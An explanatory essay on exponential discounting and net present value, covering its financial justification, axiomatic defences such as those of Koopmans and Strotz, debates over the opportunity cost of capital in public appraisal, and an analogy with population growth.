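# Exponential discounting and net present value: how they work and when they apply outside finance

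## How a discount factor gives future payoffs a present value

Exponential discounting is a method of comparing payoffs that arrive at different times. It multiplies a payoff due t periods from now by a number between 0 and 1 raised to the power t, so each extra period of waiting shrinks the payoff by the same proportion. Adding up the discounted payoffs gives a single figure for a stream of gains and losses. The arithmetic is compound interest in reverse, and lenders, bond traders and company accountants use it routinely.

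The same calculation is also used outside finance. Governments use it to rank roads and flood defences, health agencies to compare treatments, and climate economists to put a price on future damage. Game theorists apply it to players who meet repeatedly, and planning researchers apply it to plans with no end date. It spread partly by analogy. In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a model of individual choice in which a person discounts future wellbeing at a constant rate. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of the evidence, attributes the model's later dominance largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula, rather than to research showing that people actually choose this way.

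Economists and philosophers still disagree about what justifies the formula outside finance. In finance, a short argument about lending and borrowing justifies it, but each step relies on a fact about markets that may not hold elsewhere.

### The formula

Take a period of one year. The discount factor, γ, is what one unit due a year from now is worth today. The discount rate, r, carries the same information as a yearly percentage: γ = 1/(1 + r). At a rate of 5%, γ is about 0.952, because 0.952 left in a bank at 5% grows to 1 in a year. A unit due in two years is worth 0.952 of 0.952, or 0.907, and a unit due in t years is worth γ^t. Multiplying a payment x_t by γ^t gives its present value. The net present value (NPV) of a project is the sum of all its present values, with costs entered as negative numbers:

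NPV = x_0 + γ·x_1 + γ²·x_2 + … + γ^T·x_T = Σ γ^t · x_t

The payments and the rate have to be in the same terms. If r is a real interest rate, with inflation taken out, the payments must be net of inflation too.

Suppose an investor can pay 1,000 now and receive 300 at the end of each of the next four years.

| Year | Payment | Value today at 5% | Value today at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
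| 1 | 300 | 286 | 273 |
| 2 | 300 | 272 | 248 |
| 3 | 300 | 259 | 225 |
| 4 | 300 | 247 | 205 |
| Total | 200 | 64 | −49 |

At a 5% discount rate, the investment adds 64 to the investor's wealth today, and at 10% it reduces that wealth by 49. The NPV is zero at about 7.7%, the break-even rate that financial analysts call the internal rate of return.

The NPV rule is to accept a project whose NPV is positive and, among rivals, to take the one with the highest. Ranking rivals by break-even rate can give a different answer. For example, a second investment also costs 1,000 and pays a single 1,300 at the end of year four. Its break-even rate is 6.8%, lower than the first's, but at a market rate of 5% its NPV is higher, at 70 against 64. At 6% the first has the higher NPV, at 40 against 30. Which project is better depends on the rate at which the investor can borrow and lend, which the break-even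 rate doesn't take into account.

A ratio of benefits to costs can also mislead, because it depends on whether an analyst enters lower carbon emissions as a benefit or higher emissions as a cost. The choice doesn't change the NPV. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) repeats this warning from the Green Book, the UK government's appraisal manual.

Freeman and Groom set out the assumptions behind writing the value of a stream of payments as a plain sum: a project scaled up k times has k times the present value, and two projects carried out together have the sum of their separate present values. Under these assumptions, an analyst can treat any project as a bundle of one-payment projects, one for each year, much as bond traders price a Treasury bond by pricing each of its payments separately.

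Theorists often treat time as continuous, in which case the factor γ^t becomes e^(−rt) and the sum becomes an integral, ∫ e^(−rt) x(t) dt. Here r is the continuously compounded rate, which is slightly lower than the yearly one. For example, 4.88% compounded continuously is equivalent to 5% paid once a year. In *Discounting for climate change*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defines the discount factor and discount rate without mentioning banks. Her discount factor for time t is the most consumption worth giving up today to gain one unit at t. Her discount rate is the proportional rate at which that factor falls as t increases. If that rate is a constant r, the factor is e^(−rt).

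### Why the investor's tastes drop out

Nothing so far explains why an investor should care about the NPV. Someone who badly needs cash this year might seem right to turn down a project that ties up 1,000 until later, whatever its NPV.

Lending and borrowing remove the difficulty. At 5%, the investor can borrow 1,064 today against the four payments of 300. After a year the debt has grown to 1,117, and the first payment reduces it to 817. After interest, the next three payments reduce it to 558, 286 and zero. The investor can therefore spend 1,000 of the loan on the project and keep 64. A patient investor can leave the 64 on deposit and have more later. At 10%, anyone can get 300 a year for four years by depositing 951 in a bank, so nobody should pay 1,000 for the project, however much they like the timing of its payments.

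Irving Fisher's *The Theory of Interest* (1930) illustrates this argument with a landowner who has three possible uses for a plot. Farming brings in $450 a year forever. Forestry brings in nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, then $500 a year forever. Mining brings in $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year after that, until the mine is exhausted after ten years. At 5%, the present values are $9,000 for farming, $8,820 for forestry and $9,110 for mining, so the owner should choose mining.

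An owner who wants a steady income also does best by mining. The mine's early receipts are far larger than such an owner needs, and lending the surplus at 5% builds a fund of $9,110 that yields $455.50 a year forever, compared with $450 from farming. An owner who prefers forestry's slow start and larger later income can copy that pattern too, and get $310, $413 and then $516 a year instead of $300, $400 and $500. In both cases the owner gets the same time pattern as the rival use would give, with more money in every year that pays anything. Fisher's separation result is that the owner can pick the stream with the highest present value regardless of personal taste, then lend or borrow to get the preferred timing.

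The interest rate, however, can change which use of the land is best. Fisher calculated that at 4.5% farming has the highest present value, $10,000, while at 4% forestry does, at $11,300 against $11,250 for farming and $9,450 for mining. In his theory, impatience still affects the choice through the market rate, which depends on the wishes of all borrowers and lenders and on the available investments. Each landowner takes that rate as given.

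Fisher called his assumption of free and riskless borrowing "a violent one". Without it, he explained, someone whose whole wealth is a young forest, and who cannot borrow against it, may have to sell land or starve. For that person, the stream with the highest present value can be the wrong choice, because the best choice also depends on when they prefer to receive income.

### Why a constant factor means an exponential

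Separation requires a market price for each future date. Those prices follow the pattern γ, γ², γ³ and so on only if a given delay multiplies value by the same factor whenever the delay begins, which separation does not itself require.

Let f(t) be the value today of one unit due in t years, with f(0) = 1. Under the condition, waiting t years and then x more multiplies value by f(t) and then by f(x):

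f(t + x) = f(t) · f(x)

If f(1) = γ, then f(2) = γ·γ, and f(t) = γ^t for any whole number of years t. One year consists of m steps of length 1/m, so f(1/m) multiplied by itself m times equals f(1). Hence f(1/m) = f(1)^(1/m), and n such steps give f(n/m) = f(1)^(n/m). Setting r = −ln f(1) turns this into f(t) = e^(−rt) for every fraction t. If f has no jumps, the same formula must hold at all the points in between, so f can only be exponential.

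Brody and Hughston (2013) give this proof for loan prices in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* and state its two premises. The first is that there is no arbitrage, meaning that no one can make a riskless profit by trading loans of different lengths against each other. The second is that the price of a loan depends only on its length, not on its starting date.

A bank that offered the same terms every year but did not use exponential discounting would lose money. Suppose it borrows and lends at simple interest of 10%, so that 1,000 becomes 1,100 after one year and 1,200 after two. A customer borrows 1,000 for two years and will owe 1,200. The customer deposits the 1,000 for one year, collects 1,100, deposits that for another year and collects 1,210. The bank loses 10, and any customer can repeat the trade. Simple interest corresponds to dividing a future sum by 1 + rt, which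 psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. In *The Arithmetic of Discounting*, the psychologist Peter Killeen (2015) describes this kind of exploitation and concludes that market forces would quickly push hyperbolic bank rates towards the exponential. He similarly argues that if large loans carried lower rates than small ones, a middleman could bundle small loans together and keep the difference.

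The customer's profit depends on the bank's promise of a 10% rate next year. If next year's one-year rate is 9.09% instead, the two deposits grow to exactly 1,200 and the gain disappears. In real markets, next year's rates are not guaranteed to match this year's, so Brody and Hughston treat the second premise as optional, because a market can rule out arbitrage and still have discount factors that are not exponential. Freeman and Groom likewise let the rate vary by date and project, and see no theoretical reason for it to be the same in early and late years. Finance therefore requires only a discount factor for each date, and a constant rate is a special case. Using a constant rate outside markets needs a separate justification, such as axioms about consistent preference.

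### Long delays and endless streams

The choice of discount rate has a moderate effect on present value over a few years, but largely determines it over centuries. The table shows what one unit received in the future is worth today.

| Rate | Due in 10 years | Due in 100 years | Due in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.905 | 0.370 | 0.137 |
| 3% | 0.744 | 0.052 | 0.0027 |
| 7% | 0.508 | 0.0012 | 0.0000013 |

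The present value of a payoff due in ten years is less than twice as large at a discount rate of 1% as at 7%. For a payoff due in 200 years, it is about 100,000 times as large. Present value also keeps shrinking at the same pace however distant the date, which has consequences that Brody and Hughston find troubling. A society may approve a project that brings a benefit in 200 years and reject one that brings the same benefit in 300. At a rate of 1%, this happens if each project costs 0.1 today per unit of benefit, since a unit due in 300 years is worth only 0.05.

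The conclusion is easy to defend when the alternative is a bank deposit. At 1% interest, 0.1 grows to 0.73 in 200 years, which is less than the project delivers, and to 1.98 in 300 years, which is more. The saver should therefore choose the project if the wait is 200 years and the deposit if it is 300. This reasoning holds only if someone can keep the money on deposit for three centuries and pass the proceeds to the people who would have benefited from the project.

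Because discounting shrinks distant payments, a stream that never ends can have a finite present value. Fisher's farm pays $450 a year forever, which at a 5% discount rate is worth $450/0.05 = $9,000 today. The first fourteen years supply about half of that total, and all the payments after the first century add $68.

Growth works against this. If a stream starts at x today and grows at rate g each year, the payment in year t has a present value of x·(γ(1 + g))^t. Each term is the previous one multiplied by γ(1 + g), so the sum is a geometric series. It equals x/(1 − γ(1 + g)) when

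γ(1 + g) < 1

and has no finite value otherwise, provided x is positive. The condition amounts to saying that g is below r. If the payments start a year from now, the total is x/(r − g). A farm whose $450 grows by 2% a year is worth $15,000 at a discount rate of 5%. With growth of 4% it is worth $45,000, and with growth of 4.9% it is worth $450,000. At 5% every payment adds the same $429 to the total, which then passes any limit. Close to the boundary, a tenth of a percentage point in an estimate of growth can matter more than every other fact about the project.

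If the discount rate is zero, γ = 1, and a stream that pays the same amount every year forever has an infinite total. A stream that pays slightly more each year does too, so the sum can no longer rank the two. Greaves lists this problem among the arguments for discounting wellbeing itself. If γ is below 1 and no payoff exceeds some amount M, the total is finite and at most M/(1 − γ).

### Money, physical goods and wellbeing

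The right rate depends on what an analyst is discounting. For money it is the interest rate. For a physical good, John Broome's *Discounting the Future* (1994) uses the good's own interest rate, the percentage by which next year's unit is cheaper than this year's when the buyer pays for both today. In his example, a bottle of wine costs $5 now and $5.25 next year, and banks pay 10%. A hundred dollars buys 20 bottles now, or grows to $110 and buys about 21 next year. A bottle for next year therefore costs about $4.75 today, and wine has an own interest rate of about 5% although money earns 10%. Most goods have positive own rates because people can get more of them later by waiting or investing. Trees left standing yield more timber next year, and factories built this year yield more goods. A good whose price rises as fast as the interest rate has an own rate of zero, so an analyst who counts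 units of that good should not discount them. Wellbeing has no market price because no one can deposit or borrow it. Broome holds that it is consistent to discount goods but not wellbeing. A person who will have more wine next year gets less from an extra bottle then, so the bottle can be worth less even if the person's wellbeing counts the same. Whether wellbeing should count for less merely because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference, is a moral question that can't be answered from prices.

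### Four facts behind the formula

The investor with 1,000 to spend can rely on the NPV because of four facts, and we can judge any use of the formula outside finance by the same facts.

People trade the good over time. The investor can swap money today for money in any of the next four years, which makes 1,064 now equivalent to 300 a year. Fisher noted that a whole society cannot do this because it has nobody outside to trade with. It can change its future income only by changing how it uses its land, labour and capital.

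The project is small, so a 1,000 loan does not change the interest rate, and ten such projects are worth ten times as much as one. Freeman and Groom warn that the value of a very large public project may not scale in this way, because its parts strengthen or weaken each other. They say that no discount rate in the usual sense then exists, and the analyst has to compare the whole state of the economy with and without the project.

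This example assumes that the investor knows the rate. An investor who knew only that it lay between 5% and 10% could not tell whether the project would gain 64 or lose 49. Uncertain payments are easier to handle. Analysts replace each payment with its expected value and, if the project tends to do badly when the wider economy does, add a premium to the rate. Both steps require probabilities, and Freeman and Groom accept that nobody may be able to provide them for some events, such as nuclear war or an asteroid strike.

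The present value of four payments is always finite, but an endless stream has a finite present value only if the payments grow at a rate below the discount rate.

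## The view that consistent choice requires a constant rate

People also make choices over time where no lending or borrowing is involved, such as when to use up a store of food or how much discomfort to accept now for better health later. Interest rates don't determine a discount factor for these choices. Many economists think people should still use one, and apply the same one to each year of delay. They argue that anyone with orderly preferences over time already ranks options as if they did this. Their argument rests on theorems from the 1950s to the 1980s about a formula that Samuelson introduced in 1937 for a different purpose.

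### Samuelson's thought experiment

Samuelson wanted to measure utility, a number for the satisfaction a person gets from a given level of spending. Ordinary purchases reveal which of two baskets of goods somebody prefers, but not how much better they find it. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, reconstructs his method. Samuelson imagined giving a person a sum of money to spend over a fixed period, with prices constant and unspent money earning interest at a known rate r. He assumed that the person spreads the spending so as to maximise

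J = ∫ e^(−δt) U(x(t)) dt

Here x(t) is spending at time t, U(x) is the utility of spending x, and δ is the constant rate at which the person discounts future utility. The best plan satisfies U′(x) = λe^((δ − r)t), where U′ is the utility of a little extra spending and λ is a constant that depends on the size of the sum. An observer who knows r and δ can therefore work out the shape of U from the spending record. To find δ, Samuelson suggested looking for the interest rate at which the person spends at a steady pace, which is when r = δ.

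Samuelson made δ constant "for simplicity", and noticed that someone who reconsidered the plan at every moment would still make the same decisions. He called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise an integral of discounted utility, and denied any connection between this kind of utility and welfare. Loewe (2006), in *The Development of a Theory of Rational Intertemporal Choice*, traces the exponential form to compound interest, and also considers it arbitrary to split the value of a future payoff into a utility and a separate discount factor.

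### Koopmans's postulates

The economist Tjalling Koopmans looked for reasons to accept what Samuelson had assumed. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he studied rankings of consumption programmes, each of which specifies consumption for every year of an endless future. He placed conditions on the ranking of whole programmes, without assuming a discount factor, and proved that these conditions imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes.

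HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists the conditions. Continuity means that a slight change in a programme never makes its value jump. Sensitivity means that a change in the first year alone can affect how good a programme is. Separability means that the ranking of two programmes does not depend on the consumption they have in common. Stationarity means that if two programmes have the same first year, deleting that year and moving the later years up by one does not change their ranking. A person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must then prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. Koopmans also assumed that a best and a worst programme exist.

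Separability and continuity let us write the value of a programme as a sum with one term for each year, v_1(x_1) + v_2(x_2) + v_3(x_3) + …, where x_t is consumption in year t. The separability must be stronger than in Koopmans's first version, which only separates the first year from the rest. The trade-off between the first two years must also be independent of consumption in later years. Without that, a person's impatience can vary with how well off they are.

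Now take two programmes with the same first year. What ranks them is v_2(x_2) + v_3(x_3) + …. If we delete the shared year, the same amounts arrive a year earlier and the ranking depends on v_1(x_2) + v_2(x_3) + …. By stationarity the two sums must always agree, and they can do so only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. Call the multiple γ. Then v_2 is γ times v_1, v_3 is γ² times v_1, and so on. Writing u for v_1, the value of a programme is

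u(x_1) + γ·u(x_2) + γ²·u(x_3) + …

The last step is to show that γ is below 1. Suppose γ = 1, and consider a programme with one bad year followed by a good level g forever. This is worse than having g every year, so an equivalent steady programme would have to offer some level c below g. But compared with c, the original programme is worse in only one year and better in every later year, and enough small gains outweigh any single loss. It is therefore better than every steady level below g, so it has no steady equivalent. The same is true if γ is above 1. So if every programme has a steady equivalent, γ must be less than 1. This step depends on an endless future. With a final year, the other conditions would permit γ = 1, and the weights would still have the exponential form.

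HET Website treats sensitivity as an ethical condition when each period is a generation. A planner who gave all generations equal weight could destroy one in return for an endless series of tiny gains to the others. This is a serious objection to adding up utilities without discounting over an endless future, though other theorems about such futures cast doubt on whether any usable ranking can avoid all such difficulties.

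Koopmans's own version required people to rank every conceivable programme. This forces utility to have an upper limit, because otherwise some programme would grow so fast that its discounted sum was infinite. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) removes this limitation by restricting the programmes that a person has to rank. Each must be exactly as good as some steady programme, and sufficiently distant years must not be able to overturn a preference. The paper proves that, given an orderly and continuous ranking in which the first year matters, stationarity and an independent trade-off between the first two years hold if and only if the person ranks programmes by a discounted sum. The ranking determines γ uniquely, and determines u up to a choice of zero point and unit.

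The restriction has the same form as the condition for an endless stream of money to have a finite present value. If consumption grows by 4% a year and utility is its square root, utility grows by about 2% a year, so γ must be below 0.981.

### Single payments do not determine the factor

Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein (1982) studied a simpler kind of option, a single amount x that arrives at time t. They assumed that people can rank all such options, that more is better, that sooner is better for any positive amount, and that small changes in amount or date do not cause jumps in the ranking. Under their version of stationarity, someone indifferent between 1,000 now and 1,100 in a year is also indifferent between 1,000 in five years and 1,100 in six. These conditions imply that the person ranks options by γ^t·u(x).

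A short construction proves the result and shows its limits. Let γ be any number between 0 and 1. For an amount x greater than 1, let T(x) be the delay at which x is exactly as good as 1 unit now, and define u(x) as γ^(−T(x)). By stationarity, x at a later date t is as good as 1 unit at date t − T(x). The better of two options is therefore the one with the lower t − T(x), which is also the one with the higher γ^t·u(x). Amounts below 1 work the same way, except that the delay applies to the 1 unit instead of to x. The argument doesn't depend on which γ we picked, so any value between 0 and 1 works.

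For example, 0.9^t·x and 0.81^t·x² rank every option alike, because the second expression is the square of the first. The first seems to describe a person who discounts at 11% and the second a person who discounts at 23%. Fievet concludes that in this setting the rate alone cannot represent a preference for the present. Economists usually deal with this by fixing the rate first, for instance at the interest rate, and then choosing the matching utility function.

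The two formulas can rank streams of payments differently. Suppose the choice is between 100 now and 60 now plus another 60 in a year. Under the first formula, the two payments are worth 60 + 54 = 114, more than the 100. Under the second, they are worth 3,600 + 2,916 = 6,516, less than the single payment's 10,000. This is why Bleichrodt and colleagues obtain a unique factor and Fishburn and Rubinstein do not. An experimenter who asks people only about single payments therefore has to know how their utility rises with money before inferring a rate.

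### Plans that survive reconsideration

These theorems concern a single ranking made at one time. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz asked whether a person who makes the best plan today will still want to follow it later. He considered a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up, weights the utility of each date by its distance from the present, and can revise the plan at any time.

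Suppose the weights are 1 for this year, 1/2 for next year and 1/3 for the year after. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights. In 1956, a consumer with 330 units plans to use 180 that year, 90 in 1957 and 60 in 1958. In 1957, 150 units are left, but that year now has a weight of 1 and 1958 has a weight of 1/2. The consumer therefore uses 100 units instead of the planned 90 and leaves 50 for 1958, even though nothing unexpected has happened and the consumer enjoys goods as much as before.

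To avoid this, the relative weight of 1957 and 1958 must be the same whether the consumer looks from 1956 or from 1957. If λ(t) is the weight on a date t years away, λ(2)/λ(1) must equal λ(1)/λ(0). If the same condition holds for every pair of dates and every time of reconsideration, the ratio between neighbouring years is a constant, γ, so λ(t) = γ^t. Strotz called this "the harmony case". His result also holds for much more complicated problems, including ones where utility at one date depends on consumption at others, provided that the present date enters only through the weights.

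Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person whose non-constant discount rate puts them at odds with their later self, as long as they take the conflict into account. They can do so by restricting their future options. Strotz, for example, had his university salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. They can also choose the best plan among those they will actually carry out. Strotz suspected that most people start life overvaluing the near future and learn from parents and social pressure to behave as if they discounted at a constant rate.

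### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Strotz's proof assumes that weights depend only on distance from the present. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates this assumption from two others. The examples below use a choice between $100 on one date and $110 a week later.

| Property | What moves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | The payment dates | Choosing today, a person ranks $100 now against $110 next week just as they rank $100 in four weeks against $110 in five |
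| Time invariance | The payment dates and the day of choice, together | The person ranks $100 now against $110 next week in the same way today and four weeks from now |
| Time consistency | The day of choice | The person ranks $100 in week four against $110 in week five in the same way today and when week four arrives |

Any two of these properties imply the third. Moving the payments and the day of choice together is the same as moving one and then the other, so if two of these three moves never change a ranking, the third cannot change it either. No single property implies another. When Halevy measured the properties separately among students in Vancouver, about a quarter of those whose choices were time consistent did not make stationary choices.

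A person can therefore be consistent without discounting exponentially, if the weights are tied to calendar dates. Suppose someone faces a dangerous operation at the end of 2030, with an even chance of surviving it, and then a one-in-five chance of dying at the end of each later year. Seen from 2030, the weights for 2030, 2031 and 2032 are 1, 0.5 and 0.4. With logarithmic utility and 190 units to use over those years, the person plans to use 100, 50 and 40. If they survive into 2031, they have 90 units left and weights of 1 and 0.8, so they use 50 and keep 40, as planned. But seen from 2030, the first year of delay halves the value of a payoff, while the second reduces it by only a fifth. These preferences are time consistent, but they violate both stationarity and time invariance.

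### Whether to accept the conditions

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Time consistency and stationarity* that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none. In his example, a person's preferences about having wine on particular days violate stationarity, but the person has the same view today and on day 10 about whether wine on day 10 would be good.

For a society, stationarity means that a planner must trade off the 31st generation against the 32nd exactly as it trades off the first against the second. This is hard to justify if the planner knows that some danger or shortage will affect one pair and not the other. Stationarity is also harder for groups to achieve because their members may discount at different rates. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* concludes that a social ranking can be stationary only if it follows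 a single member's preferences, but that other rankings can still be time consistent if they are not time invariant.

Separability is questionable too. Fievet points out that a diner may value the first dish differently depending on whether a second will follow. Similarly, a family may find a modest income comfortable after a lean year but miserable after a rich one. Strotz's theorem allows for this dependence between years, but Koopmans's theorem and its repaired version do not, because in both the total is a sum of values assigned to each year separately.

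Another objection comes from *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013), which argues that a forward-looking person should care about their overall wellbeing in all future periods, including the pleasure or dread they will then feel about what lies ahead, and that such a person is necessarily time inconsistent. Suppose that wellbeing today equals today's utility plus 0.45 times tomorrow's wellbeing, plus 0.45² times wellbeing the day after, and so on. Utility two days from now then counts twice, once through wellbeing on that day and once through tomorrow's wellbeing, so its weight is 2 × 0.45² = 0.405. The weight is 0.45 for utility tomorrow and 0.3645 for utility three days from now. The first day of delay reduces the weight by 55%, and each later day reduces it by only 10%. If the person cared only about today's utility and tomorrow's wellbeing, the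 weights would fall exponentially.

Some critics deny that rational choice requires consistency itself. Loewe argues that it is not a necessary axiom and calls it an "invisible straitjacket" on the development of the theory. The philosopher Craig Callender (2021) also disputes exponential discounting as the standard for individuals.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders can answer the calendar examples by discounting only for delay itself. Strotz noted that he might give extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it was his birthday, but he can instead treat the champagne as more enjoyable on that date. Likewise, the patient's chance of surviving the operation can go into the probabilities. There seems to be no reason for a year of delay alone to matter more in 2030 than in 2031. Time invariance is then plausible, and together with time consistency it implies stationarity. *Temporal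 neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* offers a related defence that starts from neutrality between times, which philosophers more often use to argue against discounting.

This reply works, but it narrows what the theorem covers. The constant factor now applies to utility after an analyst has accounted for risk and changing circumstances. If the patient's adviser applied one constant rate to the payoffs themselves, the advice would be wrong. The reply also does not answer Galperti and Strulovici's objection, because in their case the unequal weights come from how a person cares about later wellbeing, not from any fact about a date.

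A defender of this view can add that inconsistency wastes resources. The consumer with 330 units would pay in 1956 to lock in the plan for 1957, then pay again in 1957 to get out of it. This is a good reason to choose consistent preferences if one can, but a weaker one for a person who already has inconsistent preferences. That person may do well enough with Strotz's second strategy, which is to plan only what they will carry out.

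Changing tastes pose a different problem, particularly for governments, where officials with different priorities succeed one another. In *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, Webb (2026) defends a constant rate without assuming that tastes are stable. He compares improving a stream of outcomes during one interval with improving it during another. If an institution keeps a fixed schedule of discount factors, which improvement is better depends only on the schedule, whatever the current official values. Webb proves that the rate is constant if, in addition, two intervals that count equally today still count equally when a later official evaluates them.

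The UK's rates fail this test. According to Webb, the Treasury applies 3.5% to delays of up to 30 years and 3% to delays between 31 and 75. The rate for a year that begins 35 years from now is 3% today, but in ten years that same calendar year will be only 25 years away and its rate will be 3.5%. The relative weight of two fixed dates therefore changes merely because time has passed. A constant rate prevents this, but it does not guarantee that officials will keep to one another's plans, since they may still disagree about what is worth having, and each official in Webb's model acts as though their own tastes will last.

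Even if we grant every condition, they do not determine which rate to use, since a person with γ = 0.5 and a person with γ = 0.99 both satisfy them. Moreover, γ discounts utility, and Strotz warned readers not to confuse it with the market rate at which people discount consumption. The two rates differ for anyone who expects to be richer later, as in Broome's wine example. A constant rate for utility gives a constant rate for money only if the utility of extra money also falls at a steady pace.

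## The view that the rate should match the return on investment

One long-standing view in government economics is that the discount rate should equal the opportunity cost of capital, which is the return that a project's resources would have earned in their best alternative use. The reasoning is that a public project uses labour, materials and money that could have been invested elsewhere, so it is worth doing only if it returns more than that investment would have.

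Suppose a government can spend 1 million today on a sea wall that will prevent 50 million of flood damage in 100 years. If invested instead, the money would earn 5% a year, net of inflation. After 100 years it would grow to 1 million × 1.05^100, or about 131 million, so building the wall would leave people then 81 million poorer than investing the money would. The government could give them the same 50 million by investing 380,000 today, and people alive now could spend the other 620,000. The 380,000 is the present value of 50 million at 5%, and the wall's NPV is −620,000.

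Economists call a change that benefits some people and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. Samida and Weisbach, writing in the University of Chicago Law Review, complain that economists, lawyers and philosophers often argue for a zero discount rate while seeming to accept that such improvements are good. At a zero rate, the government would build the wall, even though the smaller investment would help future people just as much and people today more.

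The rule can also favour public spending. Greaves explains that a project that returns more than the best unfunded investment should replace some that are already funded. She cites Bjørn Lomborg, who argued in 2001 against spending on climate mitigation because many unfunded projects in poor countries offered higher returns. In *Government discounting controversies*, Spackman (2011) recalls that economists in the 1950s and 1960s argued mainly about whether governments should use the rate of return on investment or a rate based on how society values the future. He names the climate economist William Nordhaus among the few who still want the latter to match commercial returns.

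The alternative investment has to be of similar length and risk. Freeman and Groom call it a simple error to compare a safe, long-lived public project with a risky, short-lived private one, since part of the private return is a reward for risk. For a fair comparison, they use water companies. Scottish Water is publicly owned, so it falls under the Green Book's 3.5% rate. Thames Water is private, and the regulator estimates the cost of capital for such companies at about 4% after inflation. The two rates are close, as they should be if discount rates depend only on length and risk, not ownership.

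### Two returns on the same investment

Taxes make the return that savers receive lower than the return on the investment itself. Suppose a company earns 7% on new equipment and its owners keep 3% after tax. Savers base their saving on the 3%, so at the margin they value $1.03 next year the same as $1 now. Society as a whole gains 7%, because the government spends the rest on its citizens' behalf. US federal guidance issued in 2003 asked agencies to use both figures, 7% for rules that mainly displace private capital and 3% for rules that mainly reduce household consumption.

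A public project that returns 4% passes at a 3% discount rate and fails at 7%. Greaves argues that the two tests make different comparisons. The project is better than spending the money now, since people would accept a 3% return, but worse than buying equipment that returns 7%. In her view, the gap between the rates shows that society is investing too little. She adds that society may not earn the full 7% either. A factory that pollutes, for example, earns its owners more than it adds to everyone's consumption, and such side effects are widespread.

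Robinson's *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* describes the idea that lets analysts combine the two rates, which is that only consumption matters in the end and investment is a means of moving it to a later date. David Bradford turned this idea into a practical method in 1975. Analysts first convert any private investment that the project displaces into the consumption it would have produced, then discount all consumption at the savers' rate. The shadow price of capital is the present value of the consumption that one unit of private investment would have produced.

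If the company pays out its whole return, 1 million of equipment yields 70,000 of consumption a year forever, in dividends and tax-funded services. At 3% this stream is worth 70,000/0.03, or 2.33 million, so the shadow price is 2.33. If the company reinvests a share s of its return, the stream starts lower and then grows, and the shadow price becomes

V = (1 − s)·ρ / (i − s·ρ)

where ρ is the return on capital and i is the savers' rate. Reinvesting a fifth of the return raises V to 3.5. At three-sevenths, consumption grows at 3%, the same as the discount rate, and V has no finite value.

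With a shadow price of 2.33, we can calculate how large the sea wall's benefit in 100 years would have to be, assuming people consume all of it.

| What the 1 million displaces | Cost in consumption today | Benefit needed in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Only consumption | 1.00 million | 19 million |
| A quarter investment, the rest consumption | 1.33 million | 26 million |
| Only investment | 2.33 million | 45 million |

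The wall prevents 50 million of damage, so it passes in every row. If we discounted at 7%, it would need to prevent 868 million. The results differ because compounding at 7% for a century describes a company that reinvests its entire return every year, while the owners in the table spend theirs as it arrives. The two methods would give the same result if the wall, like the equipment, paid a level income forever.

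The method also supports using the savers' rate alone if people invest the same share of a project's benefits as they would have invested of its costs. The shadow price then raises costs and benefits by the same proportion and cancels out. These shares are hard to estimate. Robert Lind argued in 1990 that government borrowing displaces little private investment when capital moves freely between countries. Broughel (2021), in *Rehabilitating the Opportunity Cost of Capital in Cost–Benefit Analysis*, still finds no consensus on how to count displaced capital.

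### Growth in forests and populations

According to Broome, interest rates depend mostly on technology, and he uses growing trees as an example. If a forest owner can harvest 5% more timber by waiting a year, next year's timber must cost about 5% less than this year's when buyers pay for both today. If it cost more than that, every owner would postpone felling, and this year's timber would become scarce and expensive until some owners started felling again.

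Living populations show the same arithmetic without prices. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who was not related to Irving Fisher, compared a birth to the loan of a life, which the child repays through the later births of its own offspring. The rate of interest at which the repayments exactly cover the loan is the population's growth rate. Biologists find it with the Euler–Lotka equation, named after the mathematicians Leonhard Euler and Alfred Lotka:

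Σ λ^(−x) · l(x) · m(x) = 1

Here l(x) is the chance that a newborn female survives to age x, and m(x) is the number of daughters she has at that age. The population multiplies by λ each year once its mix of ages has settled, so 1/λ is the discount factor in place of γ.

In a hypothetical species, 60% of females survive each year and none lives beyond age three. A female has three daughters at age two and two more at age three.

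| Age x | Chance of reaching it, l(x) | Daughters, m(x) | l(x)·m(x) | Discounted, with λ = 1.2 | Reproductive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 3 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 2 | 0.432 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Total | | | 1.512 | 1 | |

The discounted column adds up to 1 when λ is 1.2, so this population grows by 20% a year. The last column is Fisher's reproductive value, the discounted number of daughters that a female of a given age can still expect:

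v(x) = (λ^x / l(x)) · Σ λ^(−y) · l(y) · m(y), summed over ages y from x upwards

A two-year-old about to breed has three daughters now and a 60% chance of two more in a year, so her value is 3 + 0.6 × 2/1.2 = 4. A one-year-old has a 60% chance of becoming a two-year-old, so her value is 0.6 × 4/1.2 = 2. She is worth more than a newborn because she has already survived a dangerous year and is closer to breeding.

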